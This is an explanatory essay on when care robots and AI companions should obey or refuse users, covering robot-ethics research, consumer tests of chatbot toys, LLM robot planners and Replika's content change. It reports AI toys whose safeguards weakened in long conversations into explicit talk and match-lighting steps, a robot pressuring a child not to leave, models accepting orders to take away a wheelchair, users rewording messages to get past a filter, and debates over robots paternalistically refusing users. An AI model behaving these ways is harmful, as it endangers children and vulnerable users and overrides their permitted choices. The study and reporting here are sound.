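The rule also gives Ruth's refusal the same weight whether or not she understands what she is refusing. Under an earlier version, human health workers were to challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision was less than fully autonomous, for instance because of pain, an irrational fear or pressure from other people. The robot's rule has no such condition, and Anderson and Anderson assume that the patient is a competent adult. A competent adult is therefore less protected from the robot than from a nurse who follows the earlier rule, although the robot can only report her and cannot make her swallow anything.

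A more practical gap is that the doctor does not enter a time after which Ruth should skip the dose. With many blood-pressure drugs, a patient who is very late taking a dose should wait for the next one. A persistent robot might talk her into taking two doses too close together.

Anderson and Anderson propose testing such rules by giving the same dilemmas to the software and to ethicists, then comparing their answers. In one test of this kind, the ethicists agreed with the software on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. That is good evidence that the software captures what ethicists think, but little evidence of what patients would accept, or of whether a robot in a real home could tell that Ruth had hidden the pill in a flowerpot. *Implementing ProSocial Rule Bending in Eldercare Robot Environment* argues that fixed rules of this type can guarantee ethical behaviour only in fairly small,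 closed systems, where the designers know every possible state.

Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, objects to using ethicists as the standard. She argues that people in a liberal democracy are entitled to their own view of a good life, so the values should come from those who receive the care. She also thinks that three duties are too few, since they leave out dignity and privacy and do not separate physical health from mental wellbeing. The finished rule is also the same for everyone. She proposes a robot that first asks its user to choose between options in a series of scenarios, then builds a profile of the user's values and keeps adjusting it. Someone who prizes independence and isn't very worried about accidents would get fewer interruptions than someone who fears lying injured on the floor.

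This seems right for the painkiller, because Ruth is the best judge of how much her knee bothers her. It is less convincing for the heart drug. Her answers to invented scenarios in March are weak evidence about why she is refusing the pill in November, and she may have a new reason, such as feeling dizzy whenever she takes it. Her answers may also have depended on the setting. If Anna sat beside her during the set-up, Ruth might have chosen what Anna wanted to hear.

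Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) defend the search for consensus because they believe people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat one another. But a poll about a robot asked for a drink suggests that agreement on how machines should treat humans may also be hard to find.

### Emma orders a drink

Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes two invented cases that the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, put to the public, receiving 325 responses. Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, has a care robot at home because she is too frail to fetch things or cook. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she orders the robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and a stroke has paralysed his right side. His doctor has put him on a healthy diet, but he orders the robot to bring him junk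 food.

Respondents could answer that the robot should obey never, sometimes, often or always. They answered once assuming the patient owned the robot and once assuming somebody else did. When the patient was the owner, more than three-quarters thought the robot should obey at least sometimes. When somebody else was, fewer than half did. The numbers choosing "sometimes" and "often" hardly changed, so most of the shift was between "always" and "never". Almost half of the people who answered "always" when the patient owned the robot switched to "never" when somebody else did.

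When the think tank asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision, respondents split evenly. That is consistent with their other answers, because the half who said yes could account for the whole shift in them.

One commenter gave the simplest reason for letting ownership matter: people should be able to do as they like with their own property. This has awkward results for companion robots. ElliQ's users lease it, so on this view they would have a weaker claim to its obedience from the start. If Anna buys a robot for Ruth, Ruth has no right to make it bring her sherry, though she would have if she had paid for it herself. Perhaps respondents took ownership as a sign of the robot's purpose. A hospital presumably sends a robot home with a patient as part of the treatment, and respondents may have felt that the robot should stick to that treatment. We can't tell from the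 poll which explanation is right, and people who choose to answer a poll about robot ethics may not think like Emma or her neighbours.

"Sometimes" is also hard to turn into a rule. It could mean allowing one drink a day, or obeying only when Emma is in reasonable health. One respondent suggested that the robot refuse once or twice, with some caring words, and then obey. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to go through the programming together.

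The doctor would add that refusing to bring alcohol is not automatically the safe choice. People who are heavily dependent on alcohol can have seizures if they stop suddenly, so doctors often supervise the process. Emma can't get a drink for herself, so a robot that always refused her would make her stop suddenly, possibly with nobody else in the house.

### Five questions before a robot says no

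Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, then both at Tufts University, have worked on how a robot could decide whether to obey an order. They borrowed an idea from linguistics. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* explains that understanding a request in its wider context depends on "felicity conditions", which include whether the listener is able to do what the speaker wants. The robot has five to check, and two magazine articles, Big Think's *Teaching Robots the Most Powerful Word in the English Language* and Elektor Magazine's *Robots Learn How to Say No*, discuss them:

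1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to carry out the order?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to?
3. Timing: can it do so now, given its other goals?
4. Social role: does its relationship to this person oblige it to obey?
5. Permissibility: would obeying violate any ethical or social norm?

If the answer to one of these questions rules the action out, the robot refuses and explains why. Elektor Magazine describes a Nao that refused a request because the person making it lacked the right social status. Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* that robots that understand language will inevitably receive orders that could harm people, and that designers have to work out how a robot should refuse as well as when.

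How a robot refuses can matter more than the refusal itself. Scheutz (2016), in *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'*, gives the example of a forgetful owner who tells an elder-care robot to wash "dirty clothes" that have just come out of the washing machine. The robot only needs to mention that the clothes are clean. If she still wants them washed, the worst result is a wasted load.

Emma's request for a drink is harder to settle. The robot knows where the whisky is, can carry a glass and has nothing more urgent to do, so three of the five conditions are met. The other two concern its social role and the norms it should follow, and the poll's respondents disagreed about both. The conditions give the robot an orderly way to apply a decision about Emma, but somebody else has to make that decision first.

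### What older people and carers would accept

ACCOMPANY, a European research project that ran for three years from 2011, tried to settle such questions for a mobile robot that would help older people stay in their own homes. It was meant for people without cognitive impairment. Draper and Sorell (2012), in *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms*, drew up the project's ethical framework, which has six values:

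- autonomy: being able to set goals in life and choose the means
- independence: being able to act on those goals without other people's permission, help or resources
- enablement: having the means to realise one's goals, including skills that the robot helps to restore
- safety: being able to avoid pain and harm readily
- privacy: being able to pursue one's goals unobserved
- social connectedness: regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers one might choose to meet

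The project's researchers ranked autonomy first because they believed older people should be able to run their lives as other adults do. They then held focus groups with older people, family carers and professional carers to see whether the participants would agree. Draper and Sorell (2014) discuss the results in *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*.

Each group considered four invented people. Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and ignores the robot's suggestions to walk to the window, then tells her nurse that she is moving around more. Nina, 70, has become rude since her stroke, and the robot won't help her until she says please. Frank, 89, has one friend to talk to about fishing, and his daughter wants the robot to steer him towards an online forum. Louis, 75, plays online poker through the robot and often falls. He once lay on the floor for several hours, and his daughters-in-law want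 the robot to alert them at once when he falls.

Participants generally thought the robot should do what a mentally capable user wanted. They opposed letting it refuse orders or reprogramming it to frustrate the user's choices. Most saw medicine reminders as uncontroversial. They were warier of a robot that tried to stop people drinking, smoking or eating badly, because people are entitled to take risks with their own health. In Nina's case, they tended to treat the robot as a servant or a machine with no right to correct her manners.

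They made exceptions for Louis. Most could not accept that a robot might leave him lying on the floor because he had told it to. Some were also happy for the robot to block him from playing poker, since he could still gamble in other ways. That reasoning would not apply to Emma, who has no other way of getting a drink.

Draper and Sorell noticed that participants changed the robot's role to suit their conclusions, treating it as a servant when they wanted it to obey and as a health professional when they wanted it to refuse. This makes the exceptions less reliable as evidence, because participants seem to have decided what the robot should do before choosing its role. The scenarios were also designed to provoke conflicts between values, which Draper and Sorell acknowledge almost certainly biased the results.

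A more recent study, *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, supports putting autonomy first in a milder setting. It involved five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders at a nursing home. The planned robot would remind residents of therapy appointments and guide them to the right room. For each of the robot's six tasks, interview participants chose the three most important values from 14 printed cards, which included autonomy, safety, privacy and wellbeing. The five groups put a resident's autonomy ahead of care.

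But a resident who refuses therapy misses one session, and the ranking might well change if she were refusing a heart drug. The same paper sums up the ACCOMPANY focus groups as giving priority to autonomy except where safety was at risk. It also describes a Korean-led study of caregivers and medical staff. The two groups made similar decisions about an older person who ignored a robot's medicine reminders, but disagreed about bathroom cameras that detect falls. The medical staff were more inclined to stop filming when the person asked, while the caregivers saw watching as part of their duty.

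### An agreement before the robot moves in

Some ACCOMPANY participants assumed that the user would have accepted certain terms when the robot arrived. Building on this assumption, Draper and Sorell propose that before a council or health authority places a robot in someone's home, it should explain what the robot can do, ask which functions would be useful and make clear how the person can refuse them or withdraw later. There would be a trial period with the robot and, ideally, one without it. The user could normally veto sharing data with particular relatives or professionals.

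The agreement would also bind the user to some extent. If Marie accepted the robot as an aid to recovery and then ignored its prompts for months, the authority could show her the record and discuss taking the robot back, but it could not force her to walk. Draper and Sorell compare returning a robot that has done its job to returning crutches after a broken leg has mended.

On medicine, the two philosophers' position is fairly close to the Andersons' rule. They think a robot might justifiably alert someone when missed doses become dangerous, and that the user should not be able to override the alarm in a serious emergency. This would be a locked rule, in the terms used earlier. Until missed doses become dangerous, they think doctors should not search the robot's records to check whether a patient is telling the truth. Other patients can mislead their doctors about their pills, and people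 should not lose that freedom because they have a robot at home. The main difference from the Andersons' rule is that Ruth would know about the alarm before accepting the robot and could decline it.

Letting the user pause the monitoring is more difficult. A pause would protect a private conversation, but an abusive carer could pressure the user into pausing it. Draper and Sorell leave open whether the robot would deter enough abuse to justify removing the off switch.

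They also worry that a machine could repeat a prompt until Marie gives in, which would wear her down rather than persuade her. Persuasion would involve giving her reasons and listening to hers. The project's tablet showed a sad face when the user didn't cooperate, and they suggest removing the face and adding an "ask me later" button. In 2014 they doubted that a robot could do more than simulate a discussion. Robots with language models can now respond to Marie's objections in detail, which might make their persuasion fairer or just harder to resist.

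### For and against overruling the user

The best argument for refusing Emma is that her order may not reflect what she wants overall. Many people with an addiction wish they could stop, and someone who asks for whisky in the evening may regret it the next morning. By refusing, the robot could be following her settled wishes rather than a passing one. Refusing to help also interferes with her less than stopping her would, and a friend who would never lock her drinks cabinet might still refuse to pour her a drink.

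The comparison with a friend is imperfect because the robot has no conscience. People can sensibly blame its maker for the drink, but not the robot itself, and a maker might reasonably decide not to sell a machine that serves alcohol to people whose doctors have told them to stop drinking.

Some arguments for refusing orders sound paternalistic but are about protecting other people. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* describes a man who orders his self-driving car to speed up on black ice, causing it to collide with another vehicle. The car should refuse for the other driver's sake, whether or not the man has a right to risk his own life. Louis's falls are an intermediate case. His daughters-in-law took turns looking after him for days after the long one, so they have a stake in the alarm, but a much weaker one in his poker.

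One argument against paternalism is that the user often knows things the robot doesn't. Ruth may be refusing the heart drug because it makes her dizzy on the stairs, and the doctor who entered its benefits may not know that. Another is that people should be treated equally. A healthy 50-year-old can ignore medical advice and buy a bottle of whisky without asking anyone, and it seems unfair for Emma to lose this freedom because her legs have failed. Finally, people who expect their robot to report or refuse them may lie to it, as Marie already lies to her nurse about walking, or switch it off and lose the reminders and the fall alarm too.

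These objections seem stronger for most everyday choices. They are weakest when the harm is serious, imminent and hard to reverse, and when the intervention leaves the person free to decide. A permanent ban on Emma's whisky doesn't meet that standard, but an alert about a missed heart drug can, because Ruth can still tell the doctor no.

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) takes the opposite policy to its limit. Its humanoid robots follow a directive to "serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and in practice they always put guarding first. They take over anything that might cause an injury, including driving, cooking and most hobbies, until people have nothing left to do but sit. They use drugs or brain surgery to make those who remain unhappy content. Their inventor, Sledge, made the directive impossible for anyone to alter, himself included, because he feared that people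 would corrupt it. He tries to destroy the machine that controls the robots but fails, and they operate on his brain. Nobody in the story can refuse or adjust the care, or order the robots to stop.

### When the person may not be able to decide

All of this assumes that the user can make the decision. Participants in the ACCOMPANY groups gave less weight to a person's wishes as mental capacity declined, especially when those wishes seemed irrational or harmful. Mild cognitive impairment affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over, according to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*. Many people with the condition can still decide whether to take a pill, and capacity can vary with the decision and the time of day.

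Medicine has a standard order of questions for this. Uniformed Services University's *"4 Box" Approach to Complicated Clinical Ethical Questions* (2021) has clinicians ask whether the patient understands the benefits and risks and has capacity. If not, they look for preferences the patient expressed earlier and for the right person to decide on the patient's behalf. According to Baylor College of Medicine (2026), that person should first use substituted judgment, choosing according to what is reliably known about the patient's beliefs and values. If there isn't enough information for that, the decision should protect the patient's interests and promote their wellbeing.

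A reminder robot can't do much of this itself. If Ruth says that she has already taken her heart pill, the robot can check its record. If she says that Anna is trying to poison her, somebody needs to find out whether she is confused, frightened or right. An alert is easier to justify here because it brings in a person, who should probably not be Anna, to assess Ruth without the robot having to decide that she lacks capacity.

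Even if Ruth lacks capacity, her objections matter. Draper and Sorell point out that forcing someone in that position can cause distress and make them afraid of the services meant to help them.

Emma might prefer to settle the matter in advance by telling the robot one morning, while sober, to bring her no more alcohol than her doctor's tapering plan allows, whatever she says in the evening. Draper and Sorell would give such an instruction some force, since they think a prior agreement can outweigh what they call a "lazy autonomous choice of the moment". But doctors normally turn to a patient's earlier wishes only once she can no longer decide for herself, and Emma may still be able to decide when she has a craving. The instruction won't help her if she can cancel it on the spot, but if she can never cancel it, she is stuck with it even after she has changed her mind for good reasons.

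ACCOMPANY's solution of taking the robot away would be cruel here, because Emma relies on it for her meals. A delay would be fairer. She could cancel the instruction whenever she liked, and the robot would obey her again the next morning.

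## Tests of whether the care holds: a talking bear and models put in charge of a robot

Emma's overnight delay would protect her only if the robot kept to it every evening, even after she had argued with it for an hour. A maker can write such a rule in an afternoon, but finding out whether a language model will follow it takes much longer. Some of the best public evidence comes from toys, because consumer groups can buy a talking teddy bear and question it for as long as they like. Many of these bears work much like companion robots for adults, with a microphone, a speaker and a licensed language model under the maker's rules.

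### The bear, the rocket and the robot

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, has published a yearly report on dangerous toys for four decades. The 2025 edition, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), was the first to test toys built on chatbots. The team bought four:

- Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, with no stated age range
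- Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket from the company Curio, for ages 3 to 12 (it has nothing to do with the chatbot of the same name)
- Miko 3, the wheeled robot that Gunawan and colleagues also bought, for ages 5 to 10
- Robot MINI, a $97 plastic robot that could not hold an internet connection for long enough to test

The researchers set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3. Kumma had no age setting. They asked the toys about knives, guns, matches, pills and plastic bags, and then about sex, illegal drugs and violence. They raised the second group early in a conversation and again in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

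| Subject | Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to find dangerous objects | Plastic bags only | Plastic bags and matches | Knives, pills, matches and plastic bags |
| Sex, drugs and violence, early on | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the child to a grown-up | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| The same subjects in long conversations | Kept to its limits | Could not hold a long conversation | Discussed explicit sexual topics in detail |

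Kumma's two failures that made the news came from different suppliers' models. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner picked another model on FoloToy's website. In the long conversations on GPT-4o, it took up a sexual topic the researcher had raised, went into more and more detail and introduced new explicit ideas. When the team switched it to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it said that matches are for grown-ups and then explained step by step how to light one.

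Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and started talking about the game to a supposed five-year-old. This failure came from the mishearing rather than from weak rules.

The researchers were adults who kept asking, and a small child is unlikely to use the same words. Murray and colleagues also give examples rather than counts, so a parent can't tell how often Kumma would go wrong in ordinary play. The examples do show that Kumma's rule against sexual talk was not locked, because a user could get past it just by talking.

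### Why long conversations weaken the rules

OpenAI had acknowledged the problem three months earlier, in a statement that Murray and colleagues quote. The company said its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

Part of the reason is probably that a language model bases each reply on all the text so far, which is the maker's system prompt followed by the conversation. If the prompt is 500 words long, it makes up most of that text in the first minute, but about 6% after an hour of conversation at 130 words a minute. Much of the rest is the model's own earlier replies, and if one of those was slightly unsuitable, the model now has an example to follow.

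The decline isn't inevitable, because models do not weigh text simply by length, and a maker can repeat the instructions or run every reply through a separate filter. Grok's limits held in PIRG's long conversations. It readily discussed the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, but when a researcher asked whether their pretend warriors would have weapons, it refused and proposed a different adventure.

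Miko 3 avoided the problem by forgetting. When a researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what it was, the toy could not answer. Murray and colleagues remark that this might make the toy less engaging but leaves fewer ways for unsuitable subjects to come up. A companion robot for adults can't easily do the same, because it would be poor company if it forgot Ruth's stomach ache from one sentence to the next.

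### Goodbyes and settings that did not work

Saying "I have to go now" should be the easiest way for a child to override a companion toy, but Miko 3 sometimes made it harder. In one exchange it put on a frightened face, moved its body as if shaking its head and suggested another activity. Asked how it would feel if the user left, it said it would be very sad. When a researcher wanted to go and play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video, though the team couldn't tell whether the company had designed it to do that. Grok sometimes objected too, while Kumma let the user go and said it would be there later.

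Some of the parental controls had no effect. The researchers paid for a Miko subscription that included screen-time limits and set a limit of 30 minutes a day, with breaks every 15 minutes. The robot kept going anyway, because the limit covered only a section of the phone app. In a week when the team used the robot for more than an hour, the app reported 19 minutes. FoloToy claimed that its website let parents monitor their child's experience, but the researchers found no information there about how a child had used the bear. None of the toys could alert a parent when a worrying subject came up or be turned off remotely.

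The earlier distinction between locked rules and adjustable settings assumes that the settings work. A parent who set Miko's time limit would reasonably have believed it was in force, and might have checked on the child less often as a result.

### The suspension and the bear's return

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, on terms it did not disclose. A spokesperson told NPR (2025) that FoloToy had violated OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18.

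On 19 November, FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, said the company had withdrawn Kumma and its other AI products from its website and was carrying out a safety audit. *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025) reported that the bear was back on sale by 28 November. FoloToy said it had reviewed, tested and strengthened its safety modules. When PIRG tried the bear again in December, it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual fetishes.

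OpenAI could end these conversations because they depended on its computers. When a child presses Kumma's paw and speaks, the toy sends the words over the internet to a model on the supplier's computers, which writes an answer for the bear to speak. If the supplier closes the toy maker's account, the model stops answering for every bear that depends on it, including those in homes where nobody has noticed anything wrong.

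Parents had much less control. They could turn the bear off, take it away or choose another AI model on the website, though in PIRG's tests the models from other suppliers had weaknesses of their own. FoloToy gave parents no transcripts or alerts, so they would have had to be in the room to know they had a reason to do any of this.

The supplier's control also has limits. OpenAI could not repair FoloToy's filters or correct a single bad conversation, and closing an OpenAI account does not stop the same bear from running on Mistral's model. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations and gives developers tools to detect harmful content, but it acted only after a consumer group had published the results. Initial checks were even weaker. For a March 2026 report, PIRG set up mock teddy-bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes each, with very little vetting,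 according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. PIRG also found Google's Gemini in toys, although Google forbids developers to use it in products for under-18s.

Shops can also intervene. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported that in December 2026 Amazon removed AI toys by eight brands, including Miko and Curio, and began requiring approval before a brand could sell such toys. AI companions for adults stayed on sale. Delisting doesn't affect toys already sold, so the campaigners also asked Amazon to warn earlier buyers and offer refunds.

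A shop or supplier may be the only party anyone can reach. In November 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) described a plush toy for three-year-olds whose maker nobody could identify. When the BBC asked it a question about sex, it gave a reply meant for someone at risk of self-harm. ElliQ also has a scripted response to signs of crisis. The toy's reply may have suited a crisis, but whatever triggered it misclassified the question.

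### What changed in the 2026 tests

PIRG tested seven AI toys in 2026, and Kumma did much better. It cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The December retest was weak evidence that the safeguards had been fixed in general, because a maker that has read a critical report can block the exact questions in it. The result from longer chats is more convincing, because that is where the safeguards had failed before.

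The repair was incomplete. *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao*, a Vietnamese article in Kiến Thức, reported that a representative of PIRG's Maryland branch said all seven toys told testers where to find some dangerous household items. The answers ranged from the likely drawer for batteries to a ten-point list of places to look for knives, which came from the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy.

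The panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, both marketed for children as young as three, also gave sexually explicit answers. The bunny had done so the year before, and Alilo said in December 2025 that it was conducting a rigorous review. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, from the California television station KERO, reports that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. Both toys would therefore have passed a ten-minute test. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, said that both began by treating the user as a child and lost track of this as the conversation went on.

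The panda could also pick up a conversation a month later, and once its safeguards had weakened, turning it off and on again did not restore them. Its owners were therefore worse off than Kumma's, because a younger child could start where a teenage brother had left off, even if a parent had turned the toy off overnight.

Cross said that Miko 3 was no longer clingy when the user left, and that parents could now disable its chatbot while keeping its games and stories. But the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, unexpectedly took photographs of a researcher, even in a "Minor Mode" that the company claims prevents new ones.

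Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and technology, reached similar conclusions in its own tests. In January 2026 it judged 27% of the responses from three toys unsuitable for children (Klein, 2026, *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*). That figure depends on what the testers chose to ask, so the share of unsuitable responses at home may differ.

Later in the year, the organisation put more than 600 prompts to five toys, all of which failed its safety checks. The number comes from IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers*, which describes tests by adults and, despite its title, no accidents. Most of the toys refused direct questions about sex or violence, but some produced sexual or violent material during pretend play, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children’s AI toys and tightens rules for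 sellers*. Refusing direct questions is easier than avoiding such material during pretend play, which takes up much of the time small children spend with a toy.

Some of these failures matter less for adults. An 81-year-old can choose to discuss sex with her robot, and she already knows where her knives are kept. The gradual weakening is more relevant, because lonely adults may talk to a companion for hours. Ruth's robot might decline to comment on her heart drug at breakfast but, after a long afternoon of sympathetic talk about her dizziness, agree that she could skip it.

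### Language models as robot planners

A talking bear can do harm only through what it says. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, released in June 2024 and published in 2025) examines what might happen if a language model also chose a robot's actions. The British and American team tested several models that were highly rated at the time.

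The first set of tests looked for discrimination in ordinary robot tasks, such as deciding how close to stand to someone, which facial expression to show, and how to act in a rescue or when helping at home. The researchers varied the description of the person by race, gender, disability, nationality, religion and combinations of these. Some outputs were openly discriminatory. They labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". This is a serious fault in a care robot, which might give less weight to a person's objections after a stroke takes away her speech.

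In the second set, the researchers gave the models instructions in ordinary language, not limited to a fixed list of commands. Some described dangerous, violent or illegal acts, such as taking away a person's wheelchair or other mobility aid. Others involved sexual predation, or contained a factual mistake that would cause an accident if the robot acted on it. Every model failed to meet the safety requirements, and the instructions that models accepted included taking away the mobility aid.

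The findings are about older models, and language models have become far more capable since 2024, so the results are not failure rates for a robot on sale in late 2026. They also cover what the models wrote, not what robots did. A real robot might have had a filter that caught the order, or might have been too clumsy to carry it out.

But a product may contain an older model. When the Atlanta station WSB-TV tested toys in April 2026 for *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’*, the Alilo bunny's box listed GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. A maker may keep an old model because it is cheap, or because replacing it would mean repeating all the tests. Buyers who read that the newest models have improved would need to find out which model the robot uses.

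Azeem and colleagues treat a system that fails a safety test as unsafe to deploy until its developers have found and dealt with the underlying cause. Robots may need to meet this strict standard even if no human carer could, because a fault in a shared model is present in every robot that uses it. When a care home catches a carer hiding a resident's walking frame, it can deal with the problem by dismissing that one person.

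The paper also helps explain how Kumma reached the shops. It describes research by Widder and Nafus, who found that AI developers often regard fairness as important but as somebody else's job. Those who build the models leave it to those who build the applications, and vice versa. PIRG found a similar pattern in toy safety. OpenAI does not allow under-13s to use its models directly and expects toy companies to keep minors safe. FoloToy sold the bear, which ran on OpenAI's model, without promising robust safeguards on its website.

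### How harmless steps add up

The mobility aid is a good test of judgement because taking it away doesn't look violent. Suppose Ruth has become unsteady and has a robot with arms, and somebody tells it to put her walking frame in the hall cupboard. The robot rolls to her chair, grips the frame, carries it down the hall and shuts the cupboard door. It does all these things whenever it tidies up, and none would be on a list of dangerous acts.

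If Ruth is asleep in bed and the robot will bring the frame back in the morning, taking it away tidies the hall and does no harm. If she is in her armchair, she can't reach the toilet or answer the door without it, and she may fall if she tries. The robot's steps are almost the same in both cases, but the second is harmful because Ruth needs the frame now, which a check that looks at each movement separately can't detect.

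SayCan, one method that Azeem and colleagues describe, shows how a planner could miss it. The robot has a fixed set of actions, and a language model estimates how likely each one is to advance the task. Gripping the frame would score well because it helps get the frame into the cupboard. The estimate measures progress on the order, so the designers would have to add a separate check on what the order does to Ruth.

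They could ban the robot from touching walking frames, but then it couldn't bring Ruth her frame in the morning. It would be better for the robot to check, before it starts, whether Ruth will still be able to get up, leave the room and call for help after it has carried out the whole plan. To do that, it needs to know that she depends on the frame, where she is sitting and whether anyone else is at home. If it doesn't know, it can ask her, which is also the simplest way to find out that she objects.

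A person may give a harmful order without meaning any harm. Azeem and colleagues give the example of a robot that contaminates food-processing machinery because someone misstated an instruction. A tired carer in Ruth's kitchen might tell the robot to fill Ruth's glass from the jug by the kettle, having forgotten that the jug contains descaler. The order sounds like good care, so a robot that checked only for bad intentions would obey it.

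The paper discusses earlier warnings that a domestic abuser could use a robot to watch, intimidate or injure someone. The abuser may well be the owner, so giving the owner's orders priority over the user's would make matters worse. Azeem and colleagues draw on the work of the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who distinguishes a system that meets its intended goals from one that avoids harming its surroundings. A robot built to obey its owner would meet its goals even when following an order to hurt someone.

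Khlaaf also recommends defining the conditions in which a system will operate and assessing its safety under those conditions. This favours robots with few functions, because a maker can test a tabletop device that only talks, gives reminders and sends messages far more thoroughly than a humanoid meant to do whatever anyone in the house asks.

### Why a written rule is weak evidence

A maker could respond to many of these worries by showing buyers the system prompt, which is more than most companies publish. It would be useful to know that the prompt contained the line "never take away a mobility aid", but the line would be evidence only of the maker's design aim. Kumma clearly had some rules, since it usually changed the subject early in a conversation, but somebody who had read them would not have predicted what it said later.

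A short test is only slightly better evidence of how a robot will behave than its care rule is. In WSB-TV's test, the Alilo bunny refused to say where to find matches. When the reporter asked a similar question another time, it suggested a kitchen drawer and offered to explain how matches work. Language models usually include some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

Suppose a companion gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of question once in 50 times. A tester who asks once has a 98% chance of getting a harmless answer. If the answers are independent, a user who asks 50 times over several months has about a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The user's chance is higher if the safeguards also weaken during long conversations, which a tester who asks only once at the start would not detect.

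Several layers of protection reduce the risk, though by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Azeem and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. If three filters each missed one dangerous reply in ten, and their misses were independent, together they would miss one in 1,000. In practice, all three might miss the same reply because it never mentions a medicine by name.

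Better evidence would come from recording what a companion does over weeks of realistic use, with its memory switched on, and repeating the test whenever the maker changes the model. ElliQ's software changes so often that a test done in spring may be out of date by summer. PIRG's hour-long conversations are a good start, but they are very short compared with months of daily use.

Physical robots need even more testing because they act so often. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) note that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and behaves as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes a day. Most might be trivial, such as a badly folded towel, but in a hospital one could kill somebody. They describe today's versatile robots as still glitchy, even though general-purpose AI models have become surprisingly good at running them. Humanoid shipments are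 nevertheless rising quickly, from about 2,500 in 2024 to a projected 82,000 in 2026.

A September 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Mint argues that a home robot should have a physical emergency stop that works without Wi-Fi, an app or the robot's cooperation. At a robot conference in Beijing that year, a humanoid lost its remote connection, fell on its back and thrashed about, and staff had to pin it down to switch it off, which Ruth could not do. Cutting the power would not always be safe either, because a robot helping her out of the bath might drop her. The stop would have to make the robot hold its position, or lower her gently, before the motors lost power.

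## Replika: users who wanted a restricted companion unrestricted

Users of Replika, a companion app, wanted looser rules, whereas critics of Kumma, the talking bear, wanted stricter ones. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, in which users acted out sexual scenes with their companions in text. Users filled their forums with angry and grieving posts. Seven weeks later, the company restored the feature for some users.

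### A companion "who cares"

Luka, a company in San Francisco, launched Replika in 2017. Users can set up their companion as a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor. On its homepage, Luka calls Replika "the AI companion who cares" and "always on your side" (quoted in Monti, 2026). The company also told buyers that the app could calm their anxiety, teach them to cope with stress and help them look for love. Anyone could chat for free, but only subscribers could use erotic role-play.

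On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy, which in practice meant closing the app there. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) sets out the reasons. Press tests had found that Replika gave children wholly unsuitable replies. Users needed to enter only a name, an e-mail address and a gender to open an account, and the app did not block those who said they were under age. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while Luka's terms allowed teenagers from 13 with a parent's permission. The regulator also counted Luka's wellbeing claims against it, because it thought an app meant to influence people's moods could increase the risks for emotionally fragile users.

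The order applied only to people in Italy and did not require Luka to remove erotic role-play. Luka blocked the app in Italy, but also removed the feature for paying adults everywhere else without warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), a working paper by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, dates the removal to 3 February, one day after the order. That is very little time to prepare a worldwide change, so the company may have been planning it already.

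Luka added a filter to the software that blocked a behaviour people were paying for, and users could not turn it off. Some looked for ways to get around the filter by wording their messages differently, and others asked for refunds.

### Who got it back

On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version. It told the Italian regulator that only users active on 1 February could have sexual conversations. Luka also told the regulator that it designs its own models for Replika's replies. Having its own models probably made the reversal easier, because a maker that licenses its model cannot bring back a version that the supplier has retired.

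The cut-off date was a poor way to protect children. Luka had added a date-of-birth check to its registration pages, but the users who kept erotic role-play had registered before then. A 16-year-old who joined in January and had a way to pay might have kept the feature, even though an adult who joined in March could not have it.

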